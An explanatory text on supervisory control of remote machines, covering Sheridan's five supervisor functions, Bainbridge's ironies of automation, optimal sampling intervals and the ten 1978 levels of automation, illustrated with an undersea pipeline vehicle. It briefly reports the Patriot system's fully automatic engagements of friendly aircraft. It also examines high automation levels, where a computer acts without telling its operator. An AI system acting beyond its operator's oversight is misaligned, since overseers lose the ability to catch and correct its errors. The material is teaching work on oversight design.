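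Suppose the valve can be turning normally, jammed, free of the jaws, or broken. A model that gives all four states equal probability contains no knowledge in this sense. One that gives them probabilities of a half, a quarter, a quarter and zero contains half a bit, and one that puts all the probability on a single state contains 2 bits, even if that state is the wrong one. Sheridan used "calibration" for how well a model's probabilities match the truth, or those of another model or a person.

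The zero in the example is dangerous because under Bayes's rule, the standard way to update a probability with new evidence, a state that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the sensors show. If the model instead gives a broken handle a starting probability of 1 per cent, a reading that is 50 times as likely with a broken handle as without one raises it to about 34 per cent. The model also can't identify a failure that its designer left out. As O'Brien notes, a predictive simulation contains only what somebody programmed into it, so it needs a fairly controlled environment.

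### One supervisor with several task computers

One human-interactive computer can serve many task-interactive computers, which would be hard under direct control. Sheridan cites simple tracking experiments suggesting that one person has great difficulty controlling several independent tasks at once, although coordinating several motions within one task can be fairly easy.

The number of machines one person can supervise depends on how long each can work alone. If a machine runs for R seconds between instructions and each instruction takes the operator S seconds, he can keep at most 1 + R/S machines busy, or six if R is 100 and S is 20. Running six machines leaves him no spare time, and if two fail at the same time, one has to wait while he deals with the other.

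Sheridan notes that the delay between the operator's computer and the remote computers may come from switching the operator's computer among machines, as well as from the communication link. In the example with six machines, each one gets the operator's attention once every two minutes, regardless of distance.

Sheridan and Hennessy point to another drawback of this kind of hierarchy. The details of what happens at one level are mostly hidden from the others, which is efficient while everything works but makes it very hard for the supervisor to work out the state of the system after a failure. The two wanted special displays for abnormal operation.

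### Two computers in one aircraft

In an aircraft, the pilot and the computers are aboard the machine they control. The pilot enters an altitude, one program accepts it and displays the plane's progress, and another moves the control surfaces to reach that altitude. Signals between the programs arrive almost at once, so stable control doesn't require separate computers, and both programs could run on one.

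The scheme still fits in an aircraft, but it divides the work by function rather than by place. The pilot is now the slowest part of the loop. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, he can use a gain of at most about 8 per second, and he has other things to do besides hold an altitude. Sheridan was already applying the idea well beyond machines on slow links in his 1976 chapter, which listed modern aircraft, nuclear power plants, large chemical plants and industrial robots among its cases.

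The simple chain is also incomplete in this case, because a pilot can look out of the window and feel the aircraft bank, getting information that has not passed through either computer. The operator of an undersea vehicle without a cable has no such independent source of information.

### A fast loop with the wrong subgoal

A stable inner loop reaches its target quickly, even when the target is wrong. For example, Brooks and Sheridan's nut program would classify slipped jaws as a free nut even if the force sensor worked perfectly.

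The US Army's Patriot missile system had a far more serious version of this problem. According to Hawley and colleagues, Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. But the system misclassified some radar tracks, which led to an "unacceptable number" of attacks on friendly forces, particularly in the war that began in 2003. If the system classifies a friendly aircraft as a hostile missile, better guidance makes the interceptor more likely to hit that aircraft.

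Only an outer loop can correct a mistake of this kind, and it needs evidence that the inner loop did not use. In the nut example, a picture of the empty jaws would be enough. If the operator's screen shows only the computer's label for a track, the operator has no separate evidence to check the label against. The operator also needs enough time to act before the inner loop finishes.

### What the diagram leaves out

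The boxes and arrows show who can send messages to whom, but not whether the human and the two computers have the same understanding of the machine. Sheridan and Hennessy reprinted a second diagram that shows this, with overlapping areas for what the person and the computers each cover. If the human-interactive computer uses a function that the operator does not know about, and does not explain it, he will mistake it for an error. If he understands only part of what a machine can do, he will give it wrong instructions. Some of the machine's behaviour may lie outside both his understanding and the human-interactive computer's model, so that according to both it "cannot happen".

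The basic chain also has only one person. Sheridan drew a separate version in which a second person can consult the same computer and give commands, and he called it much more complex. The chain does not specify what the machine should do if the link fails, so designers have to decide that separately. In the MIT group's example, a vehicle surfaces when it stops receiving commands.

The chain shows the human at the top as a single box, regardless of how well he can do the job. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its operator instead of removing them. She was writing about designs that leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The supervisor in the chain has the same responsibility when a task-interactive computer reports a failure.

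The arrows also do not show who has the authority to act. An arrow from the operator to the computer may mean that nothing happens until the operator gives an order, or that the operator can stop an action already under way. The same two computers and link could work under either rule.

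## What does a human supervisor do?

The two computers translate instructions and make the fast corrections. The person still has to decide what the machine should do, turn that into instructions, watch the result, step in when something goes wrong and use the experience next time. Sheridan called these five functions planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning.

Suppose a supervisor on a ship has to inspect 600 metres of pipeline on the seabed with a free-swimming vehicle. The vehicle can follow the pipe by itself and photograph it. Where the pipe looks corroded, the vehicle stops and presses a probe against it. The probe measures the thickness of the steel wall by sending a pulse of sound into it and timing the echo from the far side. The ship and the vehicle exchange messages over a slow sound link.

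### Planning

Sheridan and Hennessy define planning as deciding what the computer should control automatically and when to shut it down. The supervisor breaks the overall goal into subgoals, works out what the machine can do and decides the order of work. If possible, he tests the plan before the machine moves.

The supervisor works toward goals set by the people he answers to, within the limits of his equipment. The pipeline's owner wants to know whether the wall is thinner than 9 millimetres anywhere, and the battery lasts 60 minutes. Following the pipe at half a metre per second takes 20 minutes, the return takes 10, and the supervisor keeps 12 in reserve. The remaining 18 minutes allow six measurements of three minutes each.

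He could fit in a seventh by cutting the reserve to 9 minutes. To calculate whether that is worth it, he would need the probability of losing the vehicle, the probability of missing a thin spot, and a common scale for comparing the two losses. Sheridan and Hennessy reported a general belief that people were far better than computers at finding the best course in non-routine circumstances, partly because nobody could quantify such criteria or the equations for the system. In *Automation*, an undated essay, Sheridan expected that specialists in how people work with machines would have to infer these criteria on the spot instead of receiving them ready-made as they had in the past.

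The computer can look up earlier surveys and test the route on a model. The MIT group's 1978 conference paper counted both as part of planning. A test on the model might show that a current along the route would use up the reserve. But both the plan and the model assume that the probe will reach bare steel.

### Teaching

Teaching means putting the plan into a form the computer can carry out. In Hawley and colleagues' version of Sheridan's list, teaching includes changing the machine's mode of operation, resetting its control parameters and modifying its software. The supervisor chooses the commands, enters them, checks how the computer has interpreted them and tells it to start.

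The 1978 conference paper distinguished symbolic commands from analogic ones. The operator gives a symbolic command by typing a string or pressing a dedicated button. To give an analogic command, he moves a joystick or a replica of the arm in a way that resembles the movement he wants. The pipeline supervisor would probably use both, as SUPERMAN's operators did. He could type a height of 2 metres and a speed of half a metre per second, then demonstrate with a master arm how to place the probe.

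The computer can fill in details, reject an instruction that the vehicle cannot carry out, and display its interpretation before the vehicle acts. It is much less help with an instruction that is possible but wrong. Suppose the supervisor tells the vehicle to measure the wall at every dark patch. The computer would find no error in this instruction, but if the first six dark patches are weed, the vehicle will spend all 18 minutes on them and have no time left for the corrosion farther along.

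### Monitoring

While the vehicle works, the supervisor divides his attention among the displays to check that it is operating well and close to its set points, the values it should hold. He chooses what to look at, estimates the vehicle's condition, compares that with the plan and decides whether to act. Sheridan and Hennessy also counted small adjustments as monitoring, such as raising the vehicle by half a metre while automatic control continues. They divided a system's operation into starting and stopping, normal running, handling faults, and maintenance, and marked monitoring as relevant to all four.

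*The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* calls monitoring the operator's primary task, because he has to estimate the state of the system before he can decide whether it needs his help. The computer adjusts the motors faster than he can follow, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable, for example whether the pipe is still in the middle of the picture. Bainbridge found it ironic that designers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly.

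People are also poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites studies of vigilance going back to Mackworth (1950), in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a source for only about half an hour when little was happening. She concludes that an automatic audible alarm has to do this part of the monitoring. Someone must still notice when the alarm itself breaks, and making the operator keep a log does not ensure this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

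Automatic control can even hide a fault by compensating for it. If one of the vehicle's thrusters slowly weakens, the controller that keeps the vehicle on course drives it harder. The command to the thruster rises from 40 per cent of full power to 60 and then to 90, and the vehicle stays on course. Once the command reaches 100 per cent, the controller cannot compensate any further, and the vehicle turns away from the pipe. A supervisor watching only the course gets no earlier warning. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to detect unusual changes, such as the rising command, and to fail obviously.

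How closely a supervisor watches a system depends on how much he trusts it. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that he acts on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. If he trusts it too little, he spends time checking low-level functions, and at some point he would rather do the whole job himself. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath (1980) in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to his work. People can also trust a system too much. In work by Wood (1982) that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, fairly inexperienced operators sometimes left a task to the computer even though readily available evidence showed that they did it better and faster themselves.

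### How often should the supervisor look?

In 1970 Sheridan published a method for calculating how long a supervisor should wait between readings of a process. After each reading, the supervisor resets the controls to the best value he can choose from it, but this setting gradually goes out of date as conditions change. Frequent readings keep the setting current, but each one uses resources such as time, attention or capacity on the link. Sheridan used a statistical technique called preposterior analysis. Before taking a reading, the supervisor averages over all the results he might get to work out how much the reading is likely to improve his decision.

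A simple case brings out the trade-off. Random currents push the pipeline vehicle sideways. At each look, the supervisor requests a picture, measures how far the vehicle is from the line of the pipe and corrects its course. The average squared distance from the line is zero just after a look and then grows by D square metres per minute. C is the cost of a look, and T is the time between looks in minutes. If each square metre of squared distance costs one point per minute, then:

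average cost per minute = C/T + D · T/2

The first term spreads the cost of one look over T minutes. The second is the average cost of being off the line, which is half of D · T because the squared distance rises steadily from zero to D · T. A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where the two changes cancel out, at

T = √(2C/D)

If the penalty for each look is half a point and D is 0.25, the best interval between looks is √4, or 2 minutes. By the end of that interval, the vehicle is typically about 0.7 metres off the line.

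| Minutes between looks | Cost of looking | Cost of being off the line | Total per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

Because of the square root, the best interval changes less than the conditions do. If the penalty for each look quadruples, the supervisor should wait only twice as long between looks. If the squared distance grows four times as fast, he should look every minute.

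In this example the vehicle can drift away without limit. Many processes stay within bounds, for example because a sensor steers the vehicle back towards the pipe. An old reading then gradually becomes no more useful than knowing the long-run average. Suppose the squared distance again grows by 0.25 square metres per minute at first, but levels off at 1 square metre, so that t minutes after a look it averages 1 − e^(−t/4). Compared with never looking, a single look can save at most 4 points, however long the supervisor waits afterwards. If the penalty for a look is more than 4 points, he should never look.

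Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, tested whether people sample as the theory recommends. Subjects had to predict a randomly wandering signal, made by smoothing white noise with a filter, and chose when to sample it. As in the pipeline example, their score combined the average cost of sampling with the average squared difference between the signal and their setting.

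The subjects departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways. For example, they tended to avoid long intervals even when those were best. To measure such departures, Sheridan and Rouse worked out what kind of signal would have made each subject's behaviour closest to optimal, and compared it with the real signal.

For a supervisor who looks at the pipeline every minute, the same method gives a D of 1, four times the true value. He may think the currents are stronger than they are. But he would also look every minute if he judged the currents correctly and felt that a look cost only an eighth of a point, or if he gave large errors more weight than the scoring does. All three explanations fit his choice of interval, so a fitted signal shows how far he departs from the best interval but not why. The departure may not matter much, since looking twice as often as necessary raises the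 total cost in the table by only a quarter.

The calculation can be adapted to sudden faults, which do more damage the longer they go unnoticed. If a fault loses 10 points a minute until somebody sees it, and one occurs every 500 minutes on average, D · T/2 becomes (10/500) · T/2. With half a point still deducted for each look, the best interval is about 7 minutes. If the machine becomes ten times as reliable, the best interval rises to about 22 minutes. A supervisor who rarely looks at a reliable machine may therefore be behaving sensibly, but each fault then goes unnoticed for about 11 minutes on average instead of 3.5.

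### Intervening

The supervisor intervenes by interrupting the automatic control. He may stop one task and start another, take emergency action by hand, or carry out a repair. He has to work out what is wrong, put the machine into a safe state, decide whether to change its instructions or control it himself, and eventually return the work to automatic control.

At the third corroded spot, the probe gets no echo. The vehicle tries again, then hovers and reports the failure. The supervisor asks for a picture and sees a thick layer of mussels between the probe and the steel. He takes control of the arm and scrapes a patch clean, pausing after each movement because of the delay. Then he puts the probe back and gets a reading of 10.5 millimetres.

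The computer helps by holding the vehicle still, which gives the supervisor time to think. Bainbridge thinks the time available should determine who responds to a fault. If a process can go wrong within a few seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build it. If a fault develops somewhat more slowly, an operator may be able to gain time with actions he has practised until they are automatic. If the process can safely wait several minutes, he can work out what is happening before he acts. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a similar division of work in nuclear power plants, where automatic systems respond first to extreme abnormalities, while people take the follow-up actions and manage the less threatening failures entirely.

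A supervisor who has not been controlling the process also lacks a sense of what it has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In an emergency there is no time for this, so the supervisor has to act with minimal information. The pipeline supervisor has an easier task, because he can see nearly everything he needs to know about the mussels in the picture.

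### Learning

Learning means drawing on experience to plan and supervise better. The supervisor records what happened, works out why, and changes his idea of how the machine and its surroundings behave. In Hawley and colleagues' account of Sheridan's list, the purpose is to build a mental model good enough to predict situations the supervisor has not yet met.

After the dive, the pipeline supervisor knows that mussels can block the probe. If the arm brushes each spot first, a measurement takes four minutes instead of three, so only four fit into the 18 minutes. For the next section of pipe, he plans either two dives or fewer measurements at the worst spots.

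A computer that records the operation can help the supervisor find out what happened and when. It can also rerun the dive on a model to estimate what would have happened if he had chosen differently. But he may draw the wrong lesson from the record. If all the mussels were on one sunlit stretch and he plans for them everywhere, he will waste a minute at every clean spot on the next dive. He also can't learn from a problem that the computer deals with but doesn't report.

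### Loops among the functions

The five functions form a cycle, but the supervisor repeats some parts of it more often than others. Sheridan and Hennessy draw three loops. Monitoring leads back to more monitoring after little or no delay, intervening leads back to teaching after an intermediate delay, and learning leads back to planning after a long delay. These loops describe the order of a person's work, unlike the nested control loops in the hardware.

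On the pipeline, the supervisor goes round the inner, monitoring loop every two minutes. He goes round the middle loop when, after scraping off the mussels, he adds a brushing step to the program so that the vehicle can clear the next patch without him. He goes round the outer loop between dives. Sheridan and Hennessy put normal running in the inner loop, minor faults, starts and stops in the middle loop, and major ones in the outer loop.

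Hawley and colleagues based an order of training on the loops. Operators would start with monitoring and intervening, go on to learning and teaching, and study planning last. The training would be spread over a career, with periods of work between stages. This order puts people in charge of emergencies early, which is hard to reconcile with Bainbridge's doubts about whether an unskilled operator can monitor at all. It would work better if beginners had first controlled the process by hand.

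### How four roles became five

| Where the list appears | Functions |
|---|---|
| MIT conference paper, 1978 | Planning, ordering, monitoring, intervening |
| Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984 | Planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening, learning |
| Sheridan's book, 1992 | Planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening, learning |
| Sheridan's essay, undated | Planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening, learning |

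According to the 1978 conference paper, during a job the operator consults the computer or tests an action on a model, orders the teleoperator to act, adjusts the computer while watching, and sometimes takes direct control. These steps carry nothing over to the next job. Adding learning turned them into a cycle in which one job affects the plan for another.

The 1984 report also replaced "ordering" with "instructing", which it defined as programming plans into the computer. An order can be for a single action, while a program covers a series of them. In 1978, "intervening" meant that the computer traded control back to the operator, and in 1984 it also covered stopping one automatic task to start another.

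All five functions were in print by 1984. Sheridan and Hennessy credit the cycle to another 1984 work by Sheridan, so their report was probably not the first to print them. Sheridan used the familiar wording, with "teaching", in his 1992 book on telerobotics and automation, and he may have introduced it in a 1987 handbook chapter.

Calling the second function "teaching" instead of "instructing" changed little about the work, though "teaching" better describes demonstrating a movement. The boundary between teaching and monitoring did move, because adjusting a set point was part of monitoring in the 1984 report. In Hawley and colleagues' summary of the later list, resetting the computer's control parameters is teaching, and monitoring consists mostly of paying attention.

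The six-function list makes diagnosis a separate function between monitoring and intervening. A supervisor can notice a problem, such as the probe getting no echo, without knowing its cause. In the five-part list, finding that cause, the mussels, belongs partly to monitoring and partly to intervening. Separating diagnosis is useful to a designer because an alarm that helps the supervisor notice a fault may not help him explain it. Sheridan did not think any single model could cover all six functions, and compared the attempt to modelling "management".

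### Can a supervisor who rarely intervenes do it well?

The supervisor takes over when the computer cannot handle a situation, so he does the hardest manual work with little practice. This problem is central to Bainbridge's 1983 argument that an operator who takes over in abnormal conditions needs to be more skilled than average, but that automation tends to make him less skilled.

Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. A skilled operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may control the process like a beginner when he takes over. He has to wait for feedback after each action, and he cannot easily tell whether a bad result comes from a fault in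 the system or from his own clumsiness.

The supervisor's knowledge of the process also fades. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practice could replace this. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. If so, a plant could run well for years after automation before the problem appeared.

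Better automation gives a supervisor less practice at manual control. If one pipeline measurement in 50 needs a manual takeover, a supervisor who makes six measurements per dive takes over about once every eight dives. An improved probe that cuts this to one in 500 reduces takeovers to about one every 83 dives. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

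The loss of skill also matters socially, because skill gives workers status and the confidence that they can take over if necessary. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Without skill, she wrote, the job is both very boring and very responsible. Sheridan likewise listed deskilling among the ways automation can alienate people from their work.

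Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift. Where that is impractical, they need a simulator. A very simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to focus on general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for their intelligence.

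With some teleoperators, supervisors practice their manual skills as part of the job. In Brooks and Sheridan's block-sorting task, subjects picked up every block by hand and let the computer carry it away, so they used their manual skills throughout. A pipeline supervisor who places the probe himself would stay in practice in the same way, though the inspection would be slower. Hawley and colleagues say that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argued that designers should allow for active human participation even if full automation would perform better in theory.

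Another reply is for the operator and the computer to trade control back and forth during the job. Hawley and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which this arrangement produced better performance than a fixed division of tasks. That result does not show that operators keep their skills over the years. If they choose the division themselves, they may leave the difficult tasks to the computer whenever they are busy, and so miss the practice they most need. Bainbridge's paper does not measure how quickly skills fade, so a designer cannot use it to work out how many hours of manual work would be enough to maintain them.

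## What do the ten levels of 1978 say?

Supervising the pipeline inspection involves many small decisions, such as which dark patch to measure, where to place the probe and when to give up on a bad reading. Sheridan and Verplank's table lists ten ways for a human and a computer to divide one such decision. At level 1, the human decides and the computer only carries out the decision. At level 10, the computer decides what to do, whether to do it and whether to tell the human.

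### One decision at a time

The table's title limits it to a single step. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) gives that title as "Levels of automation in man-computer decision making for a single elemental decisive step". In such a step, somebody chooses one of the available actions and somebody starts it. Closing a wellhead valve takes several steps, because somebody has to choose the valve, the direction of approach, where to grip the handle and when to stop turning.

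Each step can have its own level. On a single dive, the operator might choose the valve himself (level 1), let the computer choose where to grip the handle and grip it once he approves (level 5), and let it decide when to stop turning and tell him afterwards (level 7).

According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed the levels to counter the popular notion that systems were either automated or not. The table of levels takes up three of the report's 188 pages. Its first column describes the interaction between human and computer in a sentence, the second lists what the human does, and the third lists what the computer does. Arrows between the second and third columns show how one party's action leads to the other's, so each level has its own small diagram. A footnote adds that other variations are possible.

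Johnson and colleagues point out that later authors have usually condensed the table. Even those who keep the 1978 wording tend to quote only the ten descriptions, without the columns and arrows. From the descriptions alone, a reader can tell who selects the action and who starts it at every level, but not some smaller points, such as whether the human has to ask before the computer looks for options.

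### The elements of a step

Johnson and colleagues list six elements that the table uses to build its levels:

- **Request options:** the human asks the computer what the possible actions are.
- **Get options:** the human or the computer finds the possible actions.
- **Select action:** one of them picks an action.
- **Approve action:** the human accepts the action that the computer has picked.
- **Start action:** one of them sets the action going.
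- **Tell:** the computer reports to the human.

Getting options, selecting and starting are work on the task itself. A person could do all three alone, as he does at level 1. The other elements are communication between the human and the computer, which Johnson and colleagues call a simple form of teamwork. Besides requesting options, the human can ask the computer to select an action or to tell him what it did.

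When an operator starts an action such as a grip, the computer at the arm still has to carry it out. This is true even at level 1, where the human's work ends when he turns the job over to the computer. A master-slave arm has no such handover, so strictly speaking it falls outside the table, although people often describe level 1 as manual control.

### Choosing where to grip a pipe

Suppose a two-armed undersea vehicle is working 3,000 metres from its ship. One arm has to grip a pipe to hold the vehicle steady while the other does a repair. The step is to choose where the first arm should grip and to start the grip.

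The arm can reach three places on the pipe. Place A is bare steel, but the arm has to stretch to reach it. Place B is closer but lies next to a weld that the jaws might damage. Place C is also close and is well away from the weld, but thick weed covers it, so the jaws may slip.

The computer locates the pipe by sonar, which in this example does not reveal the weed, so it rates C as the best place. An operator who sees a clear picture would choose A.

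| Level | Finds the options | Selects | Starts the grip | What the human learns from the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Human | Human | Nothing about the choice, which is his own |
| 2 | Computer | Human | Human | The options |
| 3 | Computer | Human | Human | The options and a suggestion |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Human, if he wishes | The selected action |
| 5 | Computer | Computer | Computer, if the human approves | The selected action, before it starts |
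| 6 | Computer | Computer | Computer, unless the human stops it | The selected action, in time to stop it |
| 7 | Computer | Computer | Computer | What it did, always |
| 8 | Computer | Computer | Computer | What it did, if he asks |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | Computer | What it did, if the computer decides he should know |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | Computer, if it decides to act at all | What it did, if the computer decides he should know |

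### Levels 1 to 4: the human starts the action

At **level 1**, the operator asks for a picture, finds the three places himself, picks A and sends the command to grip there. The 2019 paper *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* also says that at the lowest levels the human does everything until the computer carries out the decision.

Some later versions omit the computer's part in level 1. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft, describe the 1978 report's first level as one where the human performs the entire task. A revised eight-level scale in PetroWiki's *Levels of automation* is closer to the original, because the human does everything except the machine's actual operation.

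At **level 2**, the computer finds the options and marks them A, B and C on the picture. The operator picks one and starts the grip. This saves him the search, but if the sonar has missed a fourth good place, he may overlook it too, because he is choosing among marks on a screen instead of examining the pipe.

At **level 3**, the computer also suggests one of the options, but the operator need not follow the suggestion. The screen shows all three marks with C highlighted. The operator sees the weed and picks A instead. He still has the alternatives in front of him, so disagreeing takes no more work than choosing did at level 2.

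At **level 4**, the computer selects an action and the human may or may not carry it out. The operator now judges whether C is good enough instead of comparing three places. The description does not require the computer to show him the places it rejected, so he might accept a mediocre place without knowing a better one was available.

If the operator rejects C, he still needs somewhere to grip. He could look for a place himself, as at level 1, or ask the computer to select again. The level 4 description covers neither option, because it ends with his decision whether to use the computer's selection.

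In practice, levels 3 and 4 can look much alike. A screen with C highlighted and the other two places in faint grey could count as either. At level 3 the operator makes the selection with advice, while at level 4 the computer has already made it and the operator decides whether to act on it.

At all four levels, the arm does nothing until the operator starts it. If he leaves his desk with the computer's suggestion still on the screen, the jaws stay open.

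### Level 5: the computer needs approval

At **level 5**, the computer selects C and starts the grip itself if the human approves. This is the first level at which the computer starts the action.

The operator may hardly notice the change from level 4, since at both levels he presses one button to let the grip go ahead. At level 4 the grip begins as soon as the command reaches the arm, while at level 5 the button gives permission and the computer can time the grip. If a swell is pushing the vehicle back and forth, the computer can wait until the jaws are level with C and then close them. An operator who had to time the grip himself would be working from a picture several seconds old.

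He also has to consider how long his approval will make sense. If the vehicle drifts along the pipe while the computer waits a minute for the swell to pass, the computer may act on an approval he gave for a different situation. A designer could deal with this by making each approval expire.

An operator who sees the weed in time can prevent the mistake by doing nothing, because the computer isn't allowed to grip C without his approval.

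### Level 6: the human can stop the action

At **level 6**, the computer selects an action and "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". If the operator says nothing, the jaws close on C, whereas at level 5 they stay open until he approves.

How much time is plenty depends on the link and the operator. Over the sound link described earlier, the operator has a coarse picture 10 seconds after the computer announces its choice. If he needs 15 seconds to recognize the weed and decide, he sends the order to stop at 25 seconds, and it reaches the vehicle at 27. A computer that waits only 20 seconds will already have started the grip, so the operator cannot use his formal chance to object.

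The computer could send a short message that it had chosen C, without a picture. The message would reach him in about 2 seconds, but he would not be able to see the weed, which was the reason for stopping the computer.

A waiting period of 30 seconds would be long enough for this operator. If he is at his desk, level 6 saves no time, because at level 5 his prompt approval could have arrived after 27 seconds. But if he is busy with another vehicle for five minutes, the level 5 computer waits until he is free, while the level 6 computer still waits 30 seconds.

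This saving comes with more bad grips if the computer's selections are unreliable. Suppose the vehicle makes 1,000 grips and the computer selects a bad place for 100 of them. The operator recognizes nine out of ten bad places when he looks, but he is free to look within the waiting period only half the time. At level 5, if he examines every selection before approving it, 10 bad grips get through. At level 6, he examines about 50 of the bad selections in time and stops 45, so 55 get through. However, about 500 of the grips at level 5 have to wait until he is free.

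Johnson and colleagues point out that the table has no element called "stop". Yet the phrase about informing the human in time implies that he watches and assesses the computer while it works, and that he has some way to stop it. The table's elements follow one another in sequence, and a veto has to interrupt that sequence.

### Levels 7 to 9: the human hears about it afterwards

At **level 7**, the computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did. It finds the three places, selects C, closes the jaws and then sends a report.

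At level 7, the operator sees the weed too late to prevent the grip. If the report includes a picture, he needs the same 10 seconds to receive it and 15 to judge it, and his order to let go takes 2 seconds to arrive. The vehicle is holding the weed during those 27 seconds, possibly with the other arm already at work, whereas at level 6 they passed before the jaws closed.

He can at least undo a bad grip by opening the jaws. If the step were to choose where to cut the pipe, he would learn from a report afterwards about a cut he could not reverse. Both steps would be at the same level, because the table classifies steps by how the human and the computer divide them, regardless of the consequences of a mistake.

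At **level 8**, the computer tells the human what it did only if he asks. If he does ask, he can learn as much as at level 7, so the burden is on him to suspect that something needs checking. Suppose the arm makes 40 grips on a dive, two of them bad, and the operator asks about ten of the 40 at random. He misses both bad grips about 56 per cent of the time:

(30/40) × (29/39) ≈ 0.56

He would do better if he had some reason to ask about particular grips, for example because the vehicle swayed afterwards.

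At **level 9**, the computer tells the human what it did if it decides that he should know. Somebody has to give it a rule for deciding, such as reporting any grip whose force falls below a set limit within ten seconds. Under that rule, the computer sends no report if the weed compresses at first and holds the force steady.

Level 9 is weak in this kind of case. The computer chose C because it could not detect the weed, and for the same reason it has no grounds to report the choice as doubtful. It may be good at reporting difficulties it can detect, such as jaws that will not close.

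The arm does the same thing at levels 7, 8 and 9, so somebody watching the pipe could not tell which level the computer was working at. The operator could tell, because the absence of a report means something different at each level. At level 7 it means that the computer has not finished the job or that the link has failed. At level 8 it may mean only that the operator has not asked for a report. At level 9 the computer may have gripped the pipe and decided not to report it.

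### Level 10: the computer decides whether to act

**Level 10** is the only level at which the computer decides whether the job should be done. If it decides that the job should be done, it does the whole job, then tells the human if it decides that he should know.

In the pipe example, the computer might decide that the current is weak enough for the vehicle to hover without holding on, and leave the jaws open. The original description provides for a report only when the computer acts, so the operator may not be told about this decision. He would also not be told if the computer had gripped C and classed the grip as routine. If he then uses the second arm to pull hard on a stuck bolt, he does not know whether the vehicle is anchored to the pipe or he is dragging it towards the bolt.

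Levels 9 and 10 differ only in this power to decide whether to act. For a step that the vehicle must take, such as choosing where to surface when the battery is nearly empty, both levels would give the same result. The difference matters for optional steps, where doing nothing may be the right choice.

Johnson and colleagues infer from the table's elements that the human remains the supervisor at every level. Because only the human can request options and only the computer can tell the human what it did, they conclude that the human initiates the activity and has an implied duty to monitor it. On this reading, even at level 10 the operator has asked for something, and the computer decides whether to do it. But the duty to monitor is hard to fulfil at that level, since the operator may get no report and have no way of knowing whether there should be one.

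### Combinations outside the ten levels

The footnote about other variations matters because the ten levels cover only some of the possible arrangements. Three of the elements are work on the task, and either party can do each of them, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to divide the work. The table uses four of the eight:

- the human finds the options, selects and starts (level 1);
- the computer finds the options, and the human selects and starts (levels 2 and 3);
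- the computer finds the options and selects, and the human starts (level 4);
- the computer does all three (levels 5 to 10).

The computer takes over the three elements of the task in the order they occur, starting with the search for options. Once it performs all three, the levels differ only in human approval, reports to the human and, at level 10, who decides whether to act. Six of the ten levels therefore divide the work on the task in the same way.

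One of the arrangements missing from the table would suit the pipe rather well. The operator could find the options by marking the weed-free places in the picture, and the computer could then select the one that is easiest to reach and start the grip. This would use the operator's eyes to spot the weed and the computer's information about the arm to judge the reach.

A designer can also combine the rules for approval with the rules for reports. Before acting, the computer may need the human's approval, may have to give him time to object, or may need neither. Afterwards it may report always, on request or at its own discretion, which makes nine combinations. Levels 7, 8 and 9 are the three in which the computer needs no approval and gives no advance notice. The descriptions of levels 5 and 6 cover only what happens before the action, not what the computer reports afterwards.

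Johnson and colleagues filled this gap in a diagram that they label as an altered excerpt of level 6. To show all the basic elements in one diagram, they kept the advance notice and the chance to stop the action from level 6 and added the report on request from level 8. They thought the footnote made this a fair use of the table. In their version, the computer announces that it will grip C, gives the operator time to stop it, closes the jaws, and then tells him what it did only if he asks.

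## Why do the levels turn on who proposes, who decides and who can stop the action?

The 1978 table ranks ways to divide one decision between human and machine, according to who finds the possible actions, who picks one, and whether the human must approve it or can stop it. It could instead have ranked machines by how long they can work alone or how hard their tasks are. Sheridan later explained why he and Verplank wanted levels between manual and automatic, but his explanation doesn't cover why they built the levels from these powers, so this part of the answer is an inference.

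### Manual, automatic and in between

In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan discusses Fitts's list before explaining how the levels countered the all-or-nothing view of automation. Fitts published the list in 1951 to compare what people and machines do better. On his list, people are better at perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, while machines are better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly. A designer who follows the list gives each function to whichever side does it better, and the list has no entry for a function that the two carry out together.

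*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an article in *Ergonomics*, supports Sheridan's account. It says that researchers had traditionally assigned each task to either the human or the machine, and had only "more recently" discussed levels in between as a way to keep operators involved. This suggests that the all-or-nothing habit lasted well beyond 1978.

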